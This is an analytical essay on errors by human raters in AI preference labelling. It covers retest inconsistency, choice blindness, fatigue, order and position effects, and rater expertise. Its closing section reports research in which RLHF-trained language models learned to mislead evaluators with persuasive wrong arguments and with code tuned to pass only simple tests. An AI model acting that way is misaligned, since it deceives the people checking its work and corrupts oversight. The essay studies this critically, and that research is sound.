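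Shvets's expert had written the label scheme, so unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain the low agreement on functions. If all seven functions were equally common, the κ values would mean that the expert repeated the same label on only 29% to 39% of the text. In the same sessions, the expert was much more consistent about where segments began. Any fatigue or inattention would have been present during both parts of the task, so the gap suggests that how much a label varies between occasions depends heavily on the question the rater is answering.

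The expert's changes of label also did not cluster on a few difficult passages. Shvets found that, in each myth, all three labels differed in slightly fewer places than they would have if the same amount of disagreement were scattered at random. If the same were true of preference labels, a search for difficult items would find little. But this is one person's reading of three unusual texts, and Shvets regards the changes as reinterpretation rather than error, since no correct answers exist.

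A supervisor can't tell from an item's low retest score whether to rewrite the item or give the raters a break. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that retests could separate opinion from confusion. If raters agree with themselves but not with each other, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they agree neither with themselves nor with each other, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may have been careless. Two researchers tested this by sorting the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They often disagreed with each other (κ between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their final categories did not predict how consistent the raters had been.

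### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Wu's experiment suggests that asking a rater to explain her first label is a poor substitute for paying for a second one. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and had to justify ten of the choices. For four of those ten, the page showed only the answer the participant had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

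Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so by this measure 91% went unnoticed. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. One participant chose an answer explaining why people associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure probably understates how much people noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the answer they had chosen, so criticizing the answer was not enough. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them objected to none of their four swaps but described the manipulation in a final questionnaire. Some other explanations matched the participant's original choice, which suggests that the participant still had some memory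 of it.

Even so, the experiment shows that a rater's fluent justification is weak evidence that she remembers her choice, and even weaker evidence that she made it carefully. This is a problem for the procedure in *VariErr NLI*, which relies on raters to reject their own errors, because raters who readily defend answers they did not choose may also defend their own mistakes.

But the experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong, because participants made each choice before the swap. A rater could choose the answer with the right dose, then defend the other answer after a swap, and her original label would still be right. She might defend it because she had forgotten the first answer, because the two seemed about equally good, or because she trusted the page to show the one she had chosen.

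Wu argues that people who notice a swap but stay silent "produce the same corrupted training signal" as people who miss it. But in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers, so the dataset contains the choice the rater actually made. The 91% figure is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong, and Wu set the share of wrong labels himself in his separate tests of reward models.

Wu would have needed participants to compare the same pairs again to measure how stable their choices were. Pairs without a swap would give a cleaner measure than swapped pairs, because the swap itself may change people's minds. Wu cites an earlier experiment on preferences between faces in which the effect of a swap carried over into later choices.

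### Inconsistent raters or different views?

Ghafouri and colleagues found repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. In 44 cases, a person gave the same answer from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers judged from the content that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to misunderstanding the task or not reading carefully, and one to a real but unsettled view. Those four are the closest to errors caused by the rater's state. In one of them, a person gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same answer, which only repeated the prompt.

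These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having different scores. They matched the ratings on prompt, answer and model, but not on the earlier conversation. One person scored the same "You're welcome" reply 100 and 50, but the reply scored 100 may have followed a more helpful exchange.

The paper's broader estimates count how often a person's scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points, so they don't provide a retest rate either. For PRISM, the estimate is about 20% in the main text and about 55% in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. Even among the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical answers.

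The finding that filtering out inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts comes from another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody scored an identical prompt twice. Instead, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme with at least five prompts:

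inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size

They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

However, the ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, not how well she repeats them, so she can have a high ratio without ever changing her mind. Suppose two raters score the same five prompts about self-harm, and that random sets of five scores from either rater have an average variance of 1,000. The first thinks the whole subject is dangerous and gives 95, 90, 100, 90 and 95, which have a variance of 14, so her ratio is about 0.01. The second objects to requests for methods but not to requests for help. She gives 10, 80, 20, 90 and 30, which have a variance of 1,064, so her ratio is about 1.06. She would count as inconsistent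 even if she gave the same five scores a month later.

The paper's statistical model of the ratio provides some support for this alternative. Differences between themes account for about half of the variance that rater traits don't explain, while differences between raters account for only about a ninth. The mix of prompts within a theme therefore seems to matter more than who rates them.

We would also expect verdicts to change if the removed raters were sincerely more permissive rather than careless. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Keeping only that half raises the average score for most prompts, so some that were just below the 50-point threshold for "harmful" will cross it.

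There is some evidence against the idea that the removed raters shared a permissive outlook. Political views, religion, education and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. If the raters did share such an outlook, the ratio might vary at least somewhat with their politics or religion, although people's views on harmful prompts need not follow either.

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared scores for prompts that made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of these pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Some of these scores may well be unstable, but the two reactor prompts had average scores of 80 and 65 across raters, so many raters probably saw a real difference in the wording. The result also does not show that the raters with high ratios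 gave the unstable scores.

The size of the filtering effect is uncertain too. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict for 17 prompts. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or about 18.6% if there were 150 in total. If the 18.6% figure comes from this sum, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

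A retest could distinguish the two explanations. The removed raters could score the same prompts again a few weeks later, in a different order. If their low harm scores stayed about the same, filtering out these raters would remove a point of view from the data. If the scores moved by tens of points, Ghafouri and colleagues would have a much stronger case that filtering removes noise.

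## How do fatigue, time pressure and order change labels?

A retest can show that a rater's labels change, but not why. To find the cause, researchers often look at how labels vary with an item's place in the session. Several possible causes grow together as the session goes on, which makes them hard to separate. By her 150th pair of answers, a rater is more tired than at the start, but she has also had more practice and has seen 149 other pairs.

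The effects of fatigue and practice can cancel out. If fatigue lowers a rater's accuracy by 5 percentage points over the day and practice raises it by 5, her accuracy stays level, and her supervisor may conclude that she doesn't tire.

Putting the items in random order makes late items no harder on average than early ones. If each rater gets a different order, researchers can also compare labels for the same item after different predecessors. But random order doesn't separate fatigue from practice, since a rater who reaches the 150th pair has already labeled 149 others over several hours. To separate the two, researchers have to vary the breaks. Suppose half of the raters rest for an hour after 100 pairs while the others carry on. Both groups have had the same practice when they reach the 101st pair, so if the rested group then labels more accurately, the rest is probably the reason. Testing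 time pressure requires a separate experiment that randomly assigns how much time each rater gets.

### Fatigue and practice

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found that agreement fell sharply during a project that ran from March to May. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement was measured with a version of κ that equals 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by choosing labels at random. This κ fell from 0.92 in the first full batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, that means any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

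The students also began to repeat themselves. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the three students showed the trend clearly, and Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a shift to autopilot. But runs of this length can arise by chance. If each label is independent of the one before, and pᵢ is the share of label i, then

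average run length = 1 / (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. If a student started labeling 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, her average run would be 1.85, even if she read every tweet carefully.

Fatigue also explains the timing poorly. κ was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within one minute of each other, 0.80 when the first and last labels were between a minute and an hour apart, 0.80 again for gaps of up to a day, and 0.65 for longer gaps. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same moment have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. But a student's energy rarely changes much within an hour, so fatigue does not easily explain the drop from 0.98 to 0.80. Students who sat together and talked about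 the tweets would produce the same pattern, even if they could not see one another's labels on the screen.

The gaps grew during the project, from less than a day on average in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. Agreement may therefore have fallen partly because the students were no longer working side by side. The later batches also coincided with tests and the end of the semester. Without gold labels, we can't tell whether the later labels were wrong more often or only agreed less with each other. The students also slept between sessions, so a decline over ten weeks is weak evidence about how a rater's labeling changes within a workday.

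Sorting the tweets by length or detected language would not have revealed what caused the decline. Overall agreement was nearly the same for the shortest tweets (κ = 0.77) and the longest (0.73). It was also the same for tweets that software recognised as Setswana and tweets that it took for a related language, and it fell in parallel for both groups. The disagreements did cluster by label, however, with students confusing negative with neutral more than three times as often as positive with neutral.

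Hata, Krishna and colleagues found almost no decline in accuracy in a much larger body of work (*A Glimpse Far into the Future*, 2017). They analysed nearly nine million labels and descriptions of photographs that online workers produced over several months. They counted a description or question as correct if a majority of other workers accepted it, and a vote as correct if it matched the majority. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

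| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe parts of a photograph | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Write questions and answers about a photograph | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Check other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The decline in the first row is small in percentage points, but errors rose by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.4%. Individual workers were also steady. Among people who wrote questions and answers, a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 points on average.

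But the start and end in the table refer to a worker's whole time on the job, which often lasted weeks, and not to a single session. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time, except in the last half hour of every four-hour session, when she is right only 70% of the time. The start, middle and end of her record each contain about the same share of these half hours, so her accuracy is about 87.5% in all three. An analysis like this one would show no change in accuracy, even though she tires in every session.

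Averaging over workers can also hide lapses. If one worker in a hundred loses 20 points of accuracy halfway through a session, the average over all workers drops by only 0.2 points.

Only 177 of the 3,913 workers who checked questions and answers reached 100 tasks, so the table leaves out anyone who got bored and quit early. For those who stayed, the record runs up to their last task, so it would probably show a long decline before they left. However, they could stop whenever they liked, and Hata and colleagues suggest that workers may take a break or leave when they feel tired, which a rater on a fixed shift cannot do. The same paper cites United States Air Force research in which airmen's mental performance kept getting worse during long, mandatory shifts.

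Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how quitting can change the data. They had 1,134 workers check descriptions of photographs and rejected work from anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below a threshold, which was 96% for some workers and 70% for others. Only some workers could see their own score. Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, so the stricter rule did not make people work harder. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% threshold and could see their score, 200 quit after falling below it. A company that compares early labels with late ones under such a rule could see accuracy rise without any rater improving.

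Workers showed some signs of reduced effort. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in their descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in their questions. About 7% of the people who wrote descriptions, and 2% of those who wrote questions, eventually repeated phrases that would suit almost any photograph. These phrases were still accurate, so the change did not show up in the accuracy figures. Reduced effort would be even harder to detect in preference labels, because a click doesn't show how carefully the rater chose.

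Practice, unlike fatigue, makes labels more reliable. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite three earlier studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. Their own analysis leaves out each rater's last labels to avoid the effects of fatigue. This is reasonable for studying learning, but it removes the part of the session where fatigue would matter most.

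In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters learn from labelling. The 25 raters were psychologists, communication experts, educators, parents and adolescents. They read dialogues and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, one speaker used to influence the other. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

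In the second round, raters took 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6 and felt more certain of their answers (3.92 on a five-point scale, up from 3.67). It is less clear whether their labels improved, because agreement between raters rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which could easily be chance. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and did not rise among the others. Raters also reported about a fifth more workload and thought they had performed worse. They may have become both more skilled and more tired, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

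Markiewicz and colleagues also tested the labels by giving them to a language model as examples and having it label 800 other dialogues. The model's labels matched the raters' majority labels somewhat better with 30 examples from the second round than with examples from the first (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). But the researchers had held a session after the first round to clear up misunderstandings, and the raters labelled both the second round and the other dialogues after it. The better match may therefore reflect a shared understanding of the instructions rather than labels that were closer to the truth.

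If practice helps first and fatigue hurts later, accuracy should rise and then fall. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* models attention as climbing during a warm-up and then declining. However, the researchers assumed this curve and generated labels that followed it, so the rise and fall in their graphs illustrates the idea but was not measured in real workers.

None of these raters compared chatbot answers. Workers in the study by Hata and colleagues took about four seconds to check a photograph, whereas comparing two long answers can take minutes. Based on this evidence, a large average decline seems unlikely when people do short tasks at their own pace and can leave when they want. The evidence doesn't show what happens when someone has to read long answers for eight hours.

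### Working fast and being rushed

Raters can work quickly without being under time pressure. The workers who checked photographs for Hata and colleagues got better at the task, speeding up by about a quarter, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per item, while their accuracy rose by almost a percentage point. The time limit could hardly have rushed them, since they had an hour for a set of 50 that took about three minutes.

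The Setswana project had a similar result. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The largest speed-up came early, while agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most sharply after the students had stopped getting faster. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that speed and quality changed independently.

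That conclusion may be too strong, because people tend to spend less time on easy items. Suppose a rater labels 800 easy items in 5 seconds each and gets 5% of them wrong. Of 200 hard items, she reads half for 15 seconds each and gets 20% wrong. She skims the other half in 5 seconds each and gets 40% wrong. In total, 80 of her 900 fast labels are wrong, or about 9%, compared with 20% of her slow labels. Her fast labels look more accurate, even though skimming doubled her error rate on the hard items.

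Only an experiment that sets the rater's time can avoid this problem. Researchers would randomly assign raters to one, two, five or ten minutes per pair, for example, and compare their labels with gold labels at each limit. The results would depend heavily on the length of the answers. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers once. With a five-minute limit, she has time to look up a fact such as a drug dose. With a two-minute limit, she has to skim both answers or stop before the end of the second. Two minutes would be plenty for a pair of tweets, so results from short texts probably do not carry over to long answers.

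Time pressure may also cause labelling errors that continue after the pressure ends. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, list the rush to finish among the causes of human labelling errors. They point out that a hurried rater may pay too little attention to the examples from which she should be learning a category. She could then keep getting that category wrong. Pandey and colleagues did not include time pressure in their experiments, so this is a hypothesis.

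Pay can pressure raters to hurry even without a time limit. Hata and colleagues cite research in which crowd workers who thought a task took too long for what it paid either dropped it or put in less effort. Researchers testing time limits would therefore have to pay raters by the hour, or at least pay every group at the same hourly rate. Otherwise, a generous limit might change nothing, because raters would still have a reason to hurry.

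### How earlier items affect later ones

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways one item can change the judgement of the next. In a contrast effect, the next item seems more different from the first than it otherwise would, as when a very tall person makes others look short. In an assimilation effect, it seems more similar, as when one unethical politician makes other politicians seem less ethical.

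Contrast and assimilation could both affect preference labels. With contrast, a rater might think a decent answer poor after reading several excellent ones. With assimilation, she might distrust a correct answer after reading several with invented facts. An order effect changes which of two answers she prefers only if it affects her judgment of one more than the other, for example because only one resembles the inaccurate answers she read earlier.

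Beck and colleagues looked for order effects in labels for 3,000 tweets. About 900 raters each saw a batch of 50 and decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. The researchers had assigned the tweets to batches randomly and in random order. The 50th tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive.

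These effects are small, and they are less certain than the published p-values suggest. Each batch was shown in the same order to all 15 people who labelled it, so the same 60 tweets always came 50th. If those happened to be milder than the 60 tweets that came first, the labels would show a decline even if the raters did not change. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could have caused the declines they found. The published standard errors are also about what one would expect if all 44,550 labels were independent, but the 15 labels for each tweet are not, because the raters all read the same words. If the correlation between two raters' labels for the same tweet is 0.3, for example, the true standard errors are about 2.3 times as large (√(1 + 14 × 0.3)). The decline for offensive language would then be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the decline for hate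 speech only about 1.7.

If the decline is real, its cause is still unknown. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom. But the decline was not clearly steeper in groups that had to click through 100 screens instead of 50. Two groups went through the whole batch twice, once for each question. A tired rater should do worse on the second pass, but only one of those groups showed a steep decline then.

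A fall in the number of "hate speech" labels does not have to mean more errors. Pandey and colleagues describe labelling in terms of signal detection theory, which separates how well a rater can tell two kinds of item apart from where she draws the line between them. Suppose 30% of tweets are hateful and a fresh rater gets 16% of each kind wrong. She labels about 36% of all tweets as hate speech. The two kinds of change then have opposite effects:

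- If she only raises her threshold, by half a standard deviation of her impressions, she labels 25% as hate speech. She misses more hateful tweets but accuses fewer harmless ones, and her total error rate falls from 16% to 14%.
- If the two kinds of tweet become half as distinct to her and she keeps her threshold midway between them, she labels 42% as hate speech, and her error rate rises to 31%.

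The decline that Beck and colleagues found looks more like the first change. After seeing dozens of nasty tweets, a rater may only call a tweet hateful if it is more extreme, which would be a contrast effect. But a tired rater who clicks "no" to save effort would also produce fewer "hate speech" labels. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show each rater the tweets in a different order and check whether a tweet is labeled "hate speech" less often right after an extreme one.

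Pandey and colleagues tested another effect of order, which depends on how long ago a rater last saw a certain kind of item. They distinguish mistakes, which a rater makes because she does not yet understand a category, from slips, which she makes even though she understands it. A slip can happen when a label she has used often comes to mind too easily, or when one she has not needed for a while does not come to mind.

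In one experiment, online workers sorted about 20 tweets from the 2017 hurricanes into categories such as damage to buildings and donations. Three of the tweets were about people affected by the storms. Two came near the beginning, separated by one other tweet, and the third came at the end after a long gap. The researchers rotated the same three tweets through these positions, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the results. Workers mislabelled the tweet in the first position 32% of the time, the second 18% of the time and the third 48% of the time.

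This fits the idea that workers had stopped thinking about the category during the gap. The p-value was 0.03, but there were only 44 responses, so the 48% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The third tweet was also the last in the list, so some workers may have lost interest. Tiredness is less likely after only 20 tweets.

Pandey and colleagues designed a second schedule, with the three tweets spaced evenly, to reveal mistakes. They expected errors to fall as workers learned the category, but the error rates were 13%, 25% and 18%, with no clear trend. Workers may need more than three examples to learn the category, or they may have already understood it from the training examples.

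A similar slip could happen with preference labels. A rater who has compared the style of 60 harmless answers may have stopped looking for dangerous advice by the time she reaches an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. She knows that safety matters more than style, and she would have noticed the dose if the previous pair had also been about medicine. The company would then find most of the labeling errors on a rare kind of item, and might conclude that the raters did not understand the guidelines.

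Earlier items can also help if they supply information. For *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) cut recordings of people talking about their lives into 2,574 short clips. Some raters heard clips from different speakers in random order, while others heard the clips from one monologue in sequence. Both groups rated how positive and how excited the speaker sounded.

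The averages differed only slightly, with positivity averaging 5.26 in random order and 5.37 in sequence. The ratings given in sequence were closer to the speakers' ratings of their own emotions. For positivity, the average distance fell from 1.20 to between 1.12 and 1.14. For excitement, it fell by 0.07 points for stressed speakers and 0.15 for others. But raters who heard the clips in sequence agreed with each other less, so a company that judged the two methods by agreement alone would have chosen random order, even though its ratings were further from the speakers' own.

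The comparison slightly favours the raters who heard the clips in sequence, because speakers had rated each monologue as a whole. A rater who hears a monologue from the beginning can form an overall impression and apply it to every clip, which would bring her closer to the speaker's single rating even if she judged the individual clips no better. The sequence group also heard the clips in a different order and with more of the story. Jaiswal and colleagues deliberately changed both because they were interested in context, but this means the differences between the groups do not measure contrast or assimilation.

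### The order of questions about one item

The questions about each item can come in different orders even when the items stay in the same order. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned raters to one of five versions of a hate speech labelling task, all with the same 3,000 tweets. Beck and colleagues later analysed the resulting labels.

| How the questions appeared | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
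|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all 50 tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all 50 tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters labelled more tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first. The difference was 1.4 percentage points when they answered both questions about one tweet at a time, and 1.7 points when they went through the batch once for each question. The first difference is only about two standard errors, even if we treat all the labels as independent. Kern and colleagues also report a much larger difference in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, where raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the question came first and 39.3%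 when it came second.

One possible explanation, which fits the hate speech labels better than the offensive language labels, is that raters use the first question to object to a nasty tweet. If they have already called it offensive, they may feel less need to call it hateful too. By the same reasoning, they should label fewer tweets offensive when that question comes second, but they mostly do not. In the earlier experiment, raters labelled 33.8% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. In the later experiment, order made almost no difference to offensive language labels when raters answered both questions for one tweet at a time.

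Order did matter for offensive language when raters went through the batch twice. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive on the first pass and 54.4% on the second. But by the second pass they had already judged 50 tweets, so fatigue again can't be separated from the effect of the first question. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may be one reason models predicted the second-pass labels less well.

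Splitting the questions over two screens raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by about 7 percentage points, a larger effect than reordering the questions within a tweet. On one screen, raters could finish a tweet with a single click, and they may have settled for the first box that seemed to fit.

Kern and colleagues use the term annotation sensitivity for effects like this, where the way people collect labels changes the labels and the models trained on them. They trained a model on the labels from each of the five versions and tested each model on labels from all five. The models differed only modestly. Accuracy averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%, and the corresponding range for hate speech was 68.1% to 70.4%.

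An effect like this is especially hard to detect from the dataset alone if every rater sees the questions in the same order, because all the labels shift together and no group of items or raters stands out. Preference projects could have the same problem if they ask raters to score each answer for accuracy or safety before choosing the better one. A rater who has just thought about safety may give it more weight when choosing. To find out, the company would have to give some raters the questions in a different order.

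### Left or right

When a rater compares two answers, one usually appears on the left or comes first. She may lean towards one side out of habit, or because she reads the first answer carefully and skims the second. The Bradley-Terry model can include such a tendency as a constant b:

P(left preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_left − r_right + b)))

If b is 0.2 and the answers are equally good, she chooses the left one 55% of the time.

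The harm from this bias depends on where the better answer appears. Suppose the true gap in scores is 1. If the better answer is always on the left, for example because the company always puts its newest model there, the estimated gap will be 1.2. If its side is random, raters choose the better answer 76.9% of the time when it is on the left and 69.0% when it is on the right. The average is 72.9%, which gives an estimated gap of 0.99, so the bias almost disappears. With a stronger tendency, b = 1, the estimated gap shrinks to 0.8 even when sides are random, because raters often choose the worse answer just for being on the left.

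The tendency may also depend on the rater's state. A tired or hurried rater might stop comparing the answers on some pairs and click on the left one. If she does this on a fraction f of pairs, and would otherwise choose each side equally often, the left answer wins with probability

(1 − f) × 0.5 + f = 0.5 + f/2

If a rater chooses the left answer 50% of the time in the morning and 56% in the late afternoon, she is probably clicking left without comparing on about 12% of the afternoon pairs. If the answers are assigned to sides at random, she will pick the worse one in about half of these, giving about 6 wrong labels per 100 pairs. The same calculation can compare raters who have two minutes per pair with raters who have ten. It doesn't require gold labels, but it does require a record of which answer was on which side. It would miss a rater who clicks on either side at random, since her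 left and right choices would still balance.

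## What happens when the rater lacks expertise or is persuaded by the answer?

Rest can reduce the errors a rater makes because of fatigue, but not those made because the rater lacks the knowledge to judge an item or believes a wrong answer. These errors depend on the combination of rater and item, so a supervisor needs to know who labelled each item to see the whole pattern.

### A chemist and a lawyer

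Suppose a chemist and a lawyer label 500 pairs of answers about chemistry and 500 about law. Each mislabels 10% of the pairs in her own field and 40% in the other. The first two rows of the table give these error rates, and the other rows give the error map, or average error rates, under three ways of assigning the work.

| | Chemistry items | Law items |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 10% | 40% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 10% |
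| Error map if assignment is random | 25% | 25% |
| Error map if each rater gets her own field | 10% | 10% |
| Error map if the chemist gets all the chemistry and the law is random | 10% | 25% |

With random assignment, each rater makes about 25 errors in her own field and 100 in the other, for a total of 250. The error rate is 25% in both subjects, so comparing them reveals no difference, although 200 of the 250 errors come from raters working outside their field. If the company matches raters to fields, the total falls to 100 and the two rates are again equal. If it matches only the chemistry items, the error rate for law is two and a half times the rate for chemistry, even though neither subject is harder.

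A supervisor with gold labels and a record of who labelled what would easily see the problem. With 250 labels for each rater in each field, the gap between error rates of 10% and 40% is about eight standard errors. Comparing the raters only with each other would not show who is right. If both label every item and err independently, they disagree on 42% of the pairs in both chemistry and law.

When raters can be persuaded, their errors depend on the answer's style as well as on whether they know the field. Suppose half of the pairs in each field contain a fluent, confident wrong answer. Outside her field, a rater gets 60% of those pairs wrong and 20% of the others, while in her own field she still gets 10% of both wrong. With random assignment, the error rate is 35% for pairs with a fluent wrong answer and 15% for the rest. An embedding that captures style could find this high-error slice,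 but it would not show that fluency raises the error rate only for raters who don't know the subject.

### How often are non-experts wrong?

A company that matches raters to items can't always rely on what raters say about their own expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" refers to one person or several. Online workers who declared expertise in English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students with such expertise were right 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the recruitment site did not make clear that the expertise meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention, so the 12-point gap between them and the self-declared experts online can't be attributed to knowledge alone.

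Confidence may not identify the reliable labels either. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts' confidence on a five-point scale averaged 3.58 when their rating was correct and 3.46 when it was wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.056, and for self-reported familiarity with the material it was even lower (0.013). Letting these experts skip items they felt unsure about would have avoided few of their errors.

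*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate for non-specialists judging text written by an AI system. Its 475 online raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and could search the web. The study selected them for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. Individual labels matched the gold labels 75.1% of the time, so about a quarter were wrong. That quarter includes cases where the rater said she couldn't confidently assess the sentence, which is much less harmful than approving a false one.

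The raters tended to mislabel the same sentences. Each sentence received 5.5 labels on average, and the most common label was right 80.6% of the time. If all sentences had been equally hard and raters had erred independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters may have shared errors because some sentences required knowledge that most of them lacked, or because some were ambiguous or had few good sources online.

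Practice partly made up for the raters' lack of expertise. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy was 82.7%, with almost a third fewer errors than before. Some of that gain may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

Non-experts can also do well on facts that anyone can look up. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowds without special training often agreed with professional fact-checkers about the truth of public statements. The workers looked for evidence and consulted several sources. Similarly, a rater can catch a wrong dose if she has time to open a reference book. A flaw in a legal argument may be harder to catch, because she has to know the law well enough to know what to search for.

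None of these studies had experts and non-experts label the same chatbot answers and counted each group's errors against a gold standard. Jain and colleagues compared ordinary raters' labels with those of better raters, not with those of specialists working under the same conditions. These studies therefore provide no measured rates to compare with the 10% and 40% in the example of the chemist and the lawyer.

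### What raters use instead of knowledge

A rater who can't tell which answer is correct still has to choose one, so she judges by the qualities she is able to assess. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic communication. The paper suggests that they may have given speakers credit for good intentions, whereas experts judged what the message said.

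Comparing two answers cancels out a rater's general leniency, but not leniency shown only to answers that obviously mean well. A rater who is lenient in this way may prefer a kind but clumsy answer to one that would have helped more.

Even when an answer is either right or wrong, raters can judge it by features other than correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. They then tested what happens when developers train a model to win the approval of such raters.

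### People's errors before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more when they were right.

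The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. They chose two tests because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

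They then drew 250 questions per task and had people judge the outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which was which.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
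| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the outputs were correct barely more often. Lower effort does not explain the extra errors, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540). The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

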